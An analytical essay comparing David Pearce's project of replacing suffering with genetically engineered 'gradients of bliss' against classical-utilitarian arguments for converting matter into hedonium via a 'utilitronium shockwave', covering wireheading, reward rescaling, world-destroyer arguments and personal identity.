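# David Pearce's Abolitionism Compared with Hedonium and the Utilitronium Shockwave

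## Pearce's proposal to replace suffering with gradients of bliss

David Pearce's abolitionist project is a plan to end involuntary suffering in all sentient life, mainly by genetic engineering, while keeping minds that think, choose and care. Many people think classical utilitarianism implies a rival goal: converting all reachable matter into hedonium, a hypothetical material that yields the most pleasure per unit of resources. The spread of hedonium through space is called a "utilitronium shockwave".

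Pearce first set out his proposal in an online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove unpleasant experience from the living world over the next thousand years or so, and that the last such experience will have a precise date. The programme covers farmed animals, whose meat he expects cultured products to displace, and wild animals, whose genomes and ecosystems he wants people to redesign. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2009), Pearce credits Lewis Mancini with the first published blueprint for a world without suffering, in 1990. The manifesto's current abstract (BLTC Research) gives the ultimate objective as a world in which "no experience falls below hedonic zero".

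### Hedonic zero, set-points and two kinds of utilitarianism

Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the point where it feels neither good nor bad. A person's hedonic set-point is the level of well-being they tend to return to after good or bad events. Pearce attributes this return to the "hedonic treadmill", a set of negative feedback mechanisms in the brain that stop most people from staying very happy for very long.

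Pearce turns to biology because of the hedonic treadmill. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, a collection of his essays, Pearce (2017) cites twin studies as evidence that the set-point for happiness is partly heritable. He concludes that wealth, political reform and even eternal youth would leave people on average about as happy as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. He concedes that this broad claim is hard to prove without better brain scanning, and the evidence he offers, suicide rates, is a crude measure of everyday happiness.

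Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize total pleasure minus total pain, weighting both equally. Negative utilitarianism puts reducing suffering first. Suppose an act would cause one person five units of pain and give a thousand people one unit of pleasure each. A classical utilitarian would approve, because the net gain is 995 units. A negative utilitarian of Pearce's kind would refuse, because he compares suffering first and considers happiness only when two options contain equal suffering.

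Pearce considers three ways of getting rid of suffering. Wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres, he sets aside for reasons that come up below. Designer drugs might one day give lifelong well-being without dulling the mind, but he doubts that even a keen abolitionist would want to medicate every child from birth. That leaves genetic change, and here he has a human model in mind: the small minority whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are nearly always very happy without being manic. The aim is to give everyone a set-point like theirs, and later a much higher one. This is recalibration: it raises a mind's hedonic range and leaves its memories, values and preferences largely in place. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can go on preferring Mozart. (Whether the recalibrated listener is still the same person is a separate question.)

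In social media posts, Pearce (2026) lists about a dozen genes whose modification might make unpleasant experience trivial. He also names obstacles, including that many genes shape each trait and each gene affects many traits. He told an interviewer in 2025 that suffering will probably last several more centuries, but in the 2026 posts he asked whether AI could help end it this century, though he fears that politics will prevent this.

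### Signals that never fall below zero

Pain is useful because it makes a person pull away from a hot stove, for example. Pearce agrees that pain and pleasure work as signals and that any replacement must serve the same function. He argues that signals require differences in feeling, but that these can all fall within the pleasant range, because intelligent behaviour depends on sensitivity to differences and not on the "absolute point on a hedonic scale". He describes a mind that works this way as animated by gradients of bliss. Touching the stove would still sharply reduce the person's pleasure, and the person would still pull away, but even the lowest point would be pleasant. Pearce compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is enjoyable throughout.

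Pearce illustrated gradients of bliss with rough numbers in *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast. He supposed that today's hedonic range runs from −10 to +10. A future civilization might have a range of +70 to +100, or one of +90 to +100, with less contrast between good and less good moments.

The figures come from Pearce, and the formulas here only illustrate them. An experience that rates x today would get the new value 85 + 1.5x, which moves the worst experience from −10 to 70 and the best from +10 to 100. For the narrower range, the formula is 95 + 0.5x.

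| Experience (invented values) | Today | Range 70 to 100 | Range 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe burn | −10 | 70 | 90 |
| Tedious afternoon | −2 | 82 | 94 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 85 | 95 |
| Good meal | +4 | 91 | 97 |
| Best day of one's life | +10 | 100 | 100 |

The change preserves every ranking. It also preserves every choice between gambles, provided the person goes by the average outcome, because averages change by the same rule as single values. Someone who prefers a sure +2 to a coin toss between −10 and +10 would, after the change, choose between a sure 88 and a coin toss averaging 85, and would still take the sure 88.

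But the amount of information can change. If a mind can distinguish n levels of feeling, one reading of its mood carries at most log₂ n bits, reached when all levels are equally likely. In whole-unit steps, today's range has 21 levels and carries up to about 4.39 bits. The range from 70 to 100 has 31 levels and carries up to about 4.95 bits, while the range from 90 to 100 has 11 and carries up to about 3.46. Uniform bliss has one level and carries none. The whole-unit step is arbitrary, and a mind that could feel half-units between 90 and 100 would again have 21 levels. The limit depends on how finely a mind can distinguish feelings, not on how high the scale is.

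Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, offers an exact parallel. Suppose the task never ends and the program discounts the future by a factor g between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for gᵗ of its face value. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c + gc + g²c + …, which sums to c/(1−g). With c = 85 and g = 0.9, the rise is 850. The rise is the same for every state and every way of behaving, so it doesn't change the gap between any two courses of action or which policy is best. Multiplying all rewards by 1.5 widens the gaps but keeps the order, so the whole rescaling from the table doesn't change the program's best policy.

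The result fails when the program can affect when the task ends. If a robot in a maze loses one point per step and receives nothing further once it leaves, its best policy is to take the shortest way out. If two points are added to every step, it gains a point per step, and its best policy is to stay inside forever. Brian Tomasik, who writes on suffering in animals and machines, notes on his website Reducing Suffering that the shift is harmless for a simple learner with a fixed lifespan, which cannot collect more bonuses by living longer. People's lifespans are not fixed, so on this model, improving all their experiences would give them more reason to stay alive and possibly less reason to finish anything. Pearce expects the change to be for the better. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that great happiness can make people more inclined to protect what they have, but the support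 he gave was an anecdote, that the happiest people he knows work on existential risk.

The mathematics refutes the objection that guidance is impossible in principle without negative values, but we can learn very little from it about felt pleasure. Reward in such a program is a number that a programmer picked, and zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, so moving it makes no difference. A brain may process gains and losses through different mechanisms, and it may stop responding to a level that never changes, so whether neurons can carry out the rescaling is a biological question.

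### Jo Cameron and the self-stimulating rat

Pearce's best-known living example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case geneticists at University College London described in 2019. They found a small deletion in a stretch of DNA now called FAAH-OUT, together with a common variant in the neighbouring gene FAAH. FAAH codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like molecule the body makes, and Cameron had unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had needed almost no pain relief after surgery that most patients find very painful. She often failed to notice cuts and burns, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her skin burning.

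In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce calls Cameron a rare genetic outlier and wants researchers to study such people for the "non-obvious pitfalls" of being innately happy. He suspects that more of them are undiscovered because, like Cameron, they assume their mood is normal.

Cameron's case shows that an adult can live a full life in ordinary society with very little distress, but it supports little beyond that. She is one person, and her deletion may not be the only cause of her condition. Her score of zero on a depression questionnaire indicates an absence of symptoms but does not measure how far above hedonic zero she lives. Her injuries are a more serious problem. In Pearce's design, a burn should feel like a sharp drop from a high level of well-being, and the person should act on it at once. Cameron often did not feel her burns at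 all. Her biology seems to have removed part of the warning system without supplying a pleasant replacement, and that replacement is the part of the proposal that most needs evidence.

The other famous case is the laboratory rat with an electrode implanted in its reward circuitry, which will press a lever for days to stimulate itself, in preference to food, sleep and sex. Pearce adds in the interview with Joy that starving rats will not cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate themselves. He was delighted when he first read about this as a teenager, because stimulation shows no tolerance (it goes on being rewarding), so everyone could be happy all the time. *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* (Sosis and Pearce, 2022) records that nobody shared his enthusiasm, and that he came to think any route to lasting happiness must preserve sensitivity to information.

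Pearce now bases his main argument against wireheading on that requirement. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he argues that self-stimulation is incompatible with intelligence or critical insight because it is "uniformly rewarding". Elsewhere he adds that wireheads, human or animal, would not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. Pearce (2015) argues that a raised set-point, unlike being "blissed out", sustains critical insight and social responsibility.

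"Uniformly rewarding" needs a qualification. Shizgal and Hernandez report in *Intracranial Self-Stimulation* that rats preferred higher-current to lower-current stimulation, even where they pressed more slowly for it. The reward therefore comes in degrees, and the animals can compare them. A wire that delivered more current when things went well and less when they went badly would, in principle, carry information. Pearce's objection holds against a constant current or a lever the animal controls, because the pleasure then has nothing to do with the state of the world. *On the neural computation of utility* supports him on a related point by arguing that stimulation engages only some of the perceptual, cognitive and motivational mechanisms an animal uses to judge the value of a goal.

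It is also unclear whether the rat is happy. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting a thing and liking it, and interprets the lever-pressing as extreme wanting that brings little enjoyment. This interpretation helps Pearce answer critics who use the rat to illustrate the future he proposes. But it is hard to reconcile with his 1995 manifesto, which described the animal as enjoying the rodent equivalent of heaven. It also means the experiment is evidence that wanting can last without fading, rather than intense pleasure.

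### Why evolution uses both pleasure and pain

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers why animals did not evolve gradients of bliss if they would work. He remains very confused about the question but suggests several possible explanations. It is easier for a body to make fire painful than to make everything except fire more pleasant. Strong feelings may also use energy, as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has proposed. Because most moments are uneventful, a brain with separate systems for reward and punishment can keep both nearly silent most of the time. A brain that used a single scale, with slow firing for bad and fast firing for good, would need a fairly high firing rate just to feel normal. Negative feedback can also teach faster. When there are two options, learning that a choice was wrong identifies the right one, while a correct choice might have been a lucky guess. This advantage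 shrinks as the number of options grows, and one study with four categories found no difference.

Pearce has a reasonable answer to all of these. They explain why pain was an effective, low-energy solution for natural selection, which favours the spread of genes regardless of how animals feel, but they do not show that pain is necessary. People who could rewrite their own genomes could presumably also feed a brain that uses more energy, although nobody knows how much more it would need.

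Tomasik borrows a harder challenge from the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines building a robot that learns only from positive reinforcement. If the robot gets pleasure from nursing an injured leg, it will try to injure itself. If it gets pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. Pearce can handle both cases because, on his scheme, injury lowers the robot's well-being. If its well-being is 90 when healthy, 70 when injured and 80 while under repair, it has a reason to seek repair but not injury. Schubert also considers this remedy, shifting the whole scale upwards until every value is positive. If the injured robot still yells and struggles for help as it did before, he doubts that the pain has gone.

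Tomasik shares the doubt because he is a functionalist, meaning he holds that a feeling is whatever plays a certain role in a mind's processing and behaviour. On his view, adding a thousand to every number would leave the feelings the same if the processing stayed the same. In his example, a severe headache is scored at +1042, a mild one at +1046 and no headache at +1047, but the headaches hurt as much as before.

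Pearce can reply in two ways. First, he identifies feelings with particular physical states of the brain, so on his view a different state could play the same role as pain but feel different. Functionalists will not accept that. The second and better reply is that recalibration would change the brain's processing. Pearce expects people with higher set-points to explore more, find more things worth doing and recover faster from setbacks, which functionalists would also count as a functional change. Tomasik concedes that people with different set-points can usually still hold down jobs and take part in society, so similar abilities can go with quite different amounts of suffering. He thinks it is probably possible to reduce suffering dramatically but probably impossible to eliminate it from a working civilization, because some systems will always have to respond to bad news much as animals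 in pain do.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about emergencies. Nobody has shown that a mild dip in a very good mood would make someone pull their hand off a stove fast enough, and Cameron's burns are a reason to worry. As a fallback, Pearce proposes handing the worst signals over to prostheses or computers that feel nothing. He once acknowledged that people might eventually hand over everything "unpleasant or mundane" and enjoy uniform bliss, but he called this speculative and thought it more prudent to aim for happiness and intelligence together.

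### The project and Pearce's own ethics

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but he wishes people would not dwell on it. The subject soon leads to what he calls the benevolent world-destroyer argument: if ending suffering is all that matters, killing everyone would be simpler than reprogramming the biosphere. He fears such talk distracts from the abolitionist project and may harm it.

Pearce insists that the project does not depend on his ethics. He thinks classical utilitarians should support it because it is "Bentham plus biotechnology", a reference to Jeremy Bentham, who founded their theory. Buddhists already give suffering a central place and would find it hard to object in principle to a biological remedy that worked. He argues to Jews, Christians and Muslims that a God of infinite mercy can hardly be less generous than the humans who imagine a world without pain. People who value many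 things, such as art, friendship and justice, still find that severe pain takes priority while it lasts, and recalibration would let them keep pursuing those things. This is a good argument for ending agony but a weaker one for ending every experience below zero, because many of these people will want to keep grief, for instance, as a fitting response to a death. Pearce replies that the function of such states can survive without the "nasty raw feels", but this will not satisfy someone who thinks that grief ought to hurt.

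Pearce admits that his reassurances are also partly tactical. He told Joy that a higher set-point obliges nobody to change their values or relationships, then described this as the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience and said that in practice the change would transform life beyond imagination. As early as 2007 he wrote that he would prefer a radical rewriting of human preferences, many of which he regards as relics of competition for mates and status, though he called that step optional.

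A world of unbroken neutral feeling would contain no suffering, so a negative utilitarian needs a further reason to want bliss. Pearce answers that negative utilitarians want to eliminate even disappointment, boredom and the faintest regret that life might not be everything one dreamed of. A superbly happy world would contain none of these, so other things being equal his ethics favours building one. This argument works for people as they are now, who would be disappointed by a merely neutral future, but less well for beings engineered never to feel disappointment. For them Pearce has to rely on the tiebreaker in his version of the theory, which says that the happier of two futures is better when both contain equal suffering. He nonetheless maintains that negative utilitarianism, unlike the classical kind, would not oblige a future superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization with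 a utilitronium shockwave.

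## The utilitronium shockwave and Pearce's response to it

Pearce's claim that classical utilitarianism would oblige a superintelligence to destroy a happy civilization depends on engineering and physics as well as ethics. Writers on the subject use four overlapping names for the materials involved, so those terms need defining before the argument is discussed.

### Hedonium, orgasmium, dolorium and utilitronium

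The opposite of hedonium is dolorium, matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a March 2012 blog post, according to *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Shulman defined dolorium in the same post.

The idea of hedonium is older than the word. By January 2011, the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had an entry created by PeerInfinity on orgasmium, a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. Editors later renamed the entry "Hedonium", but the definitions don't quite match. Orgasmium is uniform and barely conscious by definition, whereas Shulman defines hedonium by its efficiency, so a complicated mind full of memories would count as hedonium if it turned out to produce the most pleasure per joule. Most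 people assume that it wouldn't. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a mind that has only what happiness requires and is made with as few resources as possible. It adds that nobody has yet designed one.

Utilitronium is the broadest term. In the LessWrong wiki entry by Ruby, ignoranceprior and colleagues (2010), it means matter optimized for whatever someone values. For a machine that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, so utilitronium need not feel anything. Pearce uses the word to mean hedonium. It is unclear who coined the word, but both "utilitronium" and "utilitronium shockwave" were in use by 7 June 2010, when the first version of the LessWrong entry mentioned earlier comments about the concept on the site and linked to a planned entry on the shockwave.

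The shockwave would consist of von Neumann probes, machines that land somewhere, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. These probes would also turn the rest of the material into hedonium. Pearce imagines them crossing the galaxy, then the Local Cluster, then the Local Supercluster, at close to the speed of light. The accelerating expansion of the universe would seem to put everything beyond that out of reach.

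### The argument for converting everything

The case for launching the probes has five premises:

1. Only pleasure and pain matter in themselves.
2. We can add them up, with equal weight on both, and should always do whatever makes the total largest.
3. It makes no difference where or when a feeling occurs, or who has it.
4. Some arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per unit of resources than living minds do.
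5. Self-replicating probes could spread that arrangement through space.

If all five are true, the matter in every living body produces less pleasure than it could, and the matter in every dead planet produces none, so we should convert as much of both as we can into utilitronium.

Most opponents would reject the claim that only pleasure and pain matter. Pluralists generally agree with hedonists that pleasure is good in itself, but think other things are too (Pummer, 2017). A pluralist who values knowledge or friendship can accept the rest of the argument and still regard a universe of hedonium as a terrible loss.

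Negative utilitarians reject the equal weighting of happiness and suffering. People who think we have duties only to those who exist, or will exist anyway, deny that creating happy beings adds to a total we must maximize. Someone who believes in rights can accept the calculation of total happiness and still hold that killing a person is wrong, even when it frees up material for something happier.

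Economists who discount future welfare can reject the claim that dates don't matter. Pearce allows utilitarians no such escape. He argues that because they may not discount the future, they must work for the shockwave even if it is centuries or millennia away. (His sentence rules out any discount rate "indistinguishable from zero". He presumably meant "distinguishable".)

The last two premises are factual, and Pearce's own views on consciousness give reason to doubt them. An early version of the LessWrong entry suggested that a classical utilitarian's utilitronium would probably be computers simulating minds in the highest form of pleasure. Pearce thinks digital computers cannot have unified experiences, so he would expect a universe filled with them to contain no pleasure. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, an answer on the website Quora, he also raises the possibility that other solar systems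 are too distant for sentient biological beings to reach. Neither point defeats the argument, because probes that feel nothing could carry instructions for growing living tissue when they arrive.

Converting even a civilization that lives on gradients of bliss into utilitronium could greatly increase total pleasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of its minds averages 97 on a scale that ends at 100, and that a twentieth of its energy goes into feeling while the rest supports memory, perception and decisions. Holding the mind at 100 all the time would add about 3%. Using all its energy for feeling would produce twenty times as much feeling, each part at 100, for a total of 2,000 instead of 97. Nearly all the gain comes from removing thought rather than the dips in mood, so making the civilization happier wouldn't protect it from conversion. It would be safe only if intense pleasure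 needed most of the machinery of a thinking mind, and Pearce concedes in *Social Media*, a collection of his Facebook postings from 2012 and 2013, that the uniformity of utilitronium "remains to be shown".

### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers very efficient hardware that could run emulations of animal nervous systems. He uses H for the units of pleasure per joule from the hardware best at producing pleasure, and D for the units of pain per joule from the hardware best at producing pain. By symmetry, he expects by default that H = D. Evolution may have made animals' pains more intense than their pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a second and can rarely gain as much, but engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

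The ratio matters if a launch could go wrong. Suppose the probes produce hedonium with probability 1 − p and, through some error, the same mass of dolorium with probability p. If H = D, the expected total is proportional to (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, so a classical utilitarian whose only alternative is an empty universe should launch whenever p is below one half. If the same mass could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, the expected total would be proportional to 1 − 11p, and the limit on p would fall to about 9%. In either case, Pearce would refuse to launch at any p above zero.

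The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what these units are. Similarly, we couldn't say whether a joule could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride without knowing what counts as one of each. One proposal in the academic literature defines a unit as a just noticeable difference in pleasure or pain. But hardware could maximize the number of such differences without seeming to feel anything especially strong, which might strike us as cheating.

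Shulman also suggests classifying utilitarians by how much hedonium they would demand in exchange for a given amount of dolorium. Knutsson replies that this mixes two disagreements. Someone who demands a hundred joules of hedonium for each joule of dolorium may think that pain matters a hundred times as much as pleasure, or that a joule can produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure.

The objection about units is good, but it applies to far more than hedonium. If pleasures and pains cannot be added, a classical utilitarian can't choose between two hospitals either. A utilitarian who trusts rough comparisons in ordinary life could reply that they are enough for hedonium too, since its supposed advantage is so large. That reply works only if rough comparisons are still meaningful for a substance unlike any creature we know.

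Some writers deny that there is any positive quantity to maximize. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Knutsson (2017) takes a similar position in *The World Destruction Argument* and reports that even major accomplishments have brought him mainly relief. On this view, hedonium is impossible, and the probes could achieve nothing better than an empty universe.

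### Trammell's potatium shockwave

Hardware that produces the largest sum of pleasure need not produce the most intense pleasure. As Knutsson puts it, a maximizer could stack units of pleasure on top of each other or place them side by side. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, gives a reason to expect them side by side. He assumes that each further increase in the quality of an experience takes more resources than the last. Robots spreading through space would then do better to improve each planet a little and move on. The title presumably alludes to "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.

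The numbers and exact formula in this example are invented, and only the formula's convex shape comes from Trammell. Suppose the robots can do 1,040 units of work. Reaching a planet takes 4 units, and raising it to pleasure level x takes another x².

| Pleasure level | Cost per planet | Planets converted | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 208 | 208 |
| 2 | 8 | 130 | 260 |
| 5 | 29 | about 36 | about 179 |
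| 10 | 104 | 10 | 100 |

Level 2 is best, because beyond it an extra unit of pleasure takes more resources on the current planet than on a new one. In general, if reaching a planet takes F units of resources, the best level is √F, so the best level is lower when planets take fewer resources to reach.

The result changes when the robots run out of new planets to reach. If they could reach only ten, they would have the resources to bring every one up to level 10, and should do so. Similarly, Trammell argues that over a finite time horizon, expansion brings diminishing returns, so the maximizer generally moves towards higher quality. If Pearce is right about the expansion of the universe, the supply of matter is limited and the outcome would be somewhere in between.

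Trammell's argument gives no reason to spare living minds, which might be even less efficient than mediocre hedonium, but it does make the shockwave less appealing. Pearce presumes that utilitronium would feel more sublime than sexual ecstasy, and asks whether it would be so outrageous to see the history of life as a stepping stone to "cosmic nirvana". If the resources needed to produce pleasure rise much faster than its intensity, a classical utilitarian might have to give up a civilization of superhuman bliss for an immense quantity of mild contentment.

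### Pearce's view of classical utilitarians

Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism may offer the best hope of "naturalising value", or grounding claims about what ought to happen in facts about what exists. But he also thinks it commits its followers to the shockwave. In 2013 he told Toby Ord, a philosopher who had criticized negative utilitarianism, that a thoroughgoing classical utilitarian must convert Ord's own matter and energy into utilitronium, "erasing you, your memories and indeed human civilisation". He acknowledged counterarguments but was not sure that they work.

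Yet Pearce also says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss. This is consistent with their long-run duty if the happy civilization is a step toward fulfilling it. Nobody can build hedonium or the probes today, and people who are healthy, intelligent and keen to survive would be more likely to build them later. But classical utilitarians would support Pearce's project only until the technology was ready. Then, by his own account, they would have to dismantle what the project had built.

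Pearce writes that the prospect of a utilitronium shockwave "cannot motivate" anyone except a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" attracted by its simplicity. He attributes part of this lack of enthusiasm to the expected loss of self. In the forum thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Brian Tomasik also observes that utilitronium is "not widely seen as good", but he thinks that anyone who cares a lot about increasing pleasure should promote it under a better name.

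Some people do find a vision of replacement moving. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson translates, has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of happier successors, and pictures a starry sky in which each light is a blissful robot. He may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind, and his robots are wise and innovative, so he is not quite endorsing hedonium.

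Pearce advertised a talk in Nottingham called "Infinite Bliss? Countdown to a Utilitronium Shockwave", but his main worry about such debates was that "normal" people would confuse the practical case for ending suffering with wild speculation about the cosmos. He wrote that it is more fruitful to argue publicly for gradients of bliss.

### Which utilitarianism is more dangerous?

Critics usually regard negative utilitarianism as the dangerous theory because of the world-destroyer argument. Knutsson traces this objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in 1955, and to R. N. Smart in 1958. Ord repeated it in *Why I'm not a negative utilitarian* (2013) and added that a thorough negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means.

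Pearce replied that people have the comparison "back-to-front". Once intelligent beings have abolished suffering, a negative utilitarian has no duties left and can leave a happy civilization alone, while a classical utilitarian must still convert it into utilitronium. Until then, only humans or their descendants could end the suffering of wild animals, so human extinction would leave most suffering in place.

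He also answered Ord's charge that the theory is callous with a thought experiment in which a genie offers him bliss that grows faster than exponentially, in exchange for exponentially growing agony for someone else. If the bliss after t years is 2 to the power t² and the agony is 2 to the power t, both equal 2 after one year, but after five years the bliss exceeds 33 million and the agony is only 32. A classical utilitarian must accept the offer and feel better about it every year. Pearce would decline. This is a strong argument against using one person's pleasure to justify another's torture, but it doesn't address what a negative utilitarian would do with a painless way of ending the world.

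Pearce is candid about the attraction of such an ending. In his answer on longtermism, he writes that anyone who glimpsed how bad suffering can be would destroy the world to end it. He mentions a "nirvana shockwave", a change in the physical vacuum that would painlessly wipe out everything, which some negative utilitarians could count as long-term planning. He says he knows "morally serious agents" who would push humanity into extinction. In the 2025 interview with Joy, he describes reality as fundamentally evil, then adds that the world has no "OFF switch" and that engineering a vacuum change is science fiction. That is a reason not to fear him, but it depends on the state of technology, and the utilitronium shockwave is also science fiction.

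The comparison therefore depends on timing, because negative utilitarianism threatens today's world, which is full of suffering, while classical utilitarianism threatens the paradise that might replace it. Negative utilitarianism may also threaten the paradise. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that suffering would return, it would favour painless extinction, provided that extinction carried a smaller risk. Pearce wants multiple genetic safeguards against a relapse, but these would make one unlikely, not impossible. His better reply is that a surviving civilization could prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe or stop it from evolving again.

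Knutsson partly supports Pearce. He credits Pearce's postings with a case he calls Suboptimal Paradise, in which someone kills everyone in a world without suffering and replaces them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Under traditional utilitarianism, this would be right, and so would some replacements that increase suffering. If our world contained 20 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and its replacement would contain 200 and 100, the net total would rise from 10 to 100. A negative utilitarian would object to the extra 90 units of pain. Knutsson finds killing to create more happiness harder to defend than killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal. But he thinks the two theories are roughly equally likely to ever imply, in practice, that everyone should be killed, whereas Pearce claims that the classical version is the greater threat.

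Pearce also believes that ending suffering would make extinction less likely, because very happy people would not want to destroy the world. This argument should appeal to both sides. He cites Hitler's order in March 1945 to wreck Germany's infrastructure as evidence that powerful people may try to destroy everything around them when they lose. The example is weak support for a genetic remedy, since by Pearce's own account many such people are not depressed. He calls it "highly suspect" that his conclusions suit everyone so neatly, and admits that he doesn't trust his own judgement here.

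### How a classical utilitarian could refuse

A classical utilitarian can refuse to launch the shockwave for the sake of cooperation. Shulman (2019), who doesn't call himself a utilitarian, argues in answer to *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* that utilitarians should bind themselves not to harm the rest of society, because they gain more from trade with people of other values than from conflict. The commitment has to be binding because a group that could launch probes without anyone's help would no longer need trading partners, and so would have no reason to keep a merely tactical promise. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians have the same reasons to compromise.

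Moral uncertainty is another reason not to launch the shockwave. Conversion is irreversible, so someone who is only fairly confident that pleasure is all that matters has reason to wait. Pearce makes a similar case for recalibration, which he says reflects "epistemic humility" and keeps options open, perhaps for a long period of reflection. But this argument can fail if a person weighs theories by multiplying their probability by the value at stake. Even a 1% credence in classical utilitarianism may then outweigh everything else, because the shockwave would fill a galaxy cluster with pleasure. The argument needs some limit on how far one theory can dominate the rest.

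A utilitarian can also accept the conclusion and question our reaction to it. Hedonium resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being so good at turning resources into well-being that utilitarians must give it everything. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, suggests that our intuitions may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering, since helping it then seems right. This helps much less with hedonium, which can't be suffering before someone builds it. Pearce could agree to rescue Chappell's monster without agreeing to create one.

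### Changes in Pearce's position

In the May 2025 interview, Pearce keeps the central claim of his 2012 and 2013 postings, that classical utilitarians must launch the shockwave and negative utilitarians need not. He now makes it more cautiously, calling his own view less of a potential existential risk only "in that sense". He also accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, which he says he learned from Wikipedia, because he uses happiness as a tiebreaker.

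That label causes a problem he doesn't discuss. If neither a civilization living on gradients of bliss nor a universe of hedonium contains any suffering, the tiebreaker makes hedonium the better future because it is happier. If we must always choose the better future, Pearce's theory then also implies that we should start the shockwave, as long as the conversion distresses nobody. He could avoid this by holding, as he did in 2013, that our duties end when suffering does. The happier future would then be better but optional.

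Pearce's most recent statements, in posts from 2026, lean the other way. He discusses a patient whom electrical stimulation of the dorsal anterior insula, a region deep in the brain, made ecstatic. He asks why anyone would optimize only that region, and writes that superintelligence "should optimize all accessible matter and energy likewise". He also asked a dozen chatbots to outline a programme for growing clusters of the region's nerve cells in the laboratory for perpetual ecstasy, which would amount to hedonium made from living tissue. One proposed "standalone bliss reactors", while another objected that the tissue could not consent. It is hard to tell how literally he means the remark about superintelligence. Elsewhere in the posts he treats unvarying bliss as an option for the future, but "more radical" than the change he works for.

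## Personal identity and the option of converting only uninhabited matter

Pearce suspects that people dislike hedonium partly because they expect becoming it to erase their identity. One way to test this is to compare how hedonic recalibration and conversion into hedonium would each change the same person, such as a cellist who has quarrelled with her brother and can choose either.

Recalibration would leave her body much as it was, apart from some edited genes or altered brain chemistry. She would remember the quarrel, still believe her brother was in the wrong and still want to make peace. Thinking about him would feel less good than playing the cello, but it would no longer feel bad. She would keep the same first-person perspective and could tell her friends what the change was like. It is less clear whether her preferences would stay the same. If part of wanting her brother back is that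 his absence hurts, then without the pain the wish may be weaker, or a different wish.

Conversion would use a person's body as raw material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Science AMA series* that a machine pursuing only pleasure would omit any mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require, so her memories and her opinion of her brother would be lost. A point of view might remain in the thin sense that the bliss would feel like something, but nothing would make it hers rather than her neighbour's.

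### Bliss that "wouldn't be me"

Pearce explains the difference in appeal in much the same way. A recalibrated mind still seems to be one's own, while undifferentiated bliss "wouldn't be me". He presents this only as an intuition, and leaves open whether the self would survive recalibration, whether its survival matters ethically, and whether the idea of an enduring self makes sense at all.

He then challenges the intuition by pointing out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. He thinks most men behave as if such moments were too short and too rare. If a far more intense ecstasy were available indefinitely, he asks, would anyone want it to stop, and should they?

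Comparing conversion into hedonium to losing oneself in ecstasy overlooks that people are happy to lose themselves for a minute when they expect to return with their memories and plans intact. Their brains store all of that throughout, but hedonium made from a person would store none of it. It is also unsurprising that nobody would want the ecstasy to stop, since hedonium would lack the faculties for wanting that. Pearce's challenge does refute the narrower claim that a good experience must always include a sense of self. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a consciousness researcher who appeared with Pearce on the Future of Life Institute podcast, distinguishes the feeling of being a self from the facts about what continues to exist. Conversion would change those facts, whereas ecstasy only suspends the feeling.

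Two cases in the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (2019) resemble the cellist's choice. Sharon is a painter who believes she must endure recurrent depression to be creative. A medication would end the depression but alter her personality, and she would give up painting for other work she found just as fulfilling. Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, could undergo "the magnificent alteration", which would erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to make her happy. Hawkins thinks most readers will agree that Sharon's change would be good for her, and she shares the common intuition that Chloe's would not.

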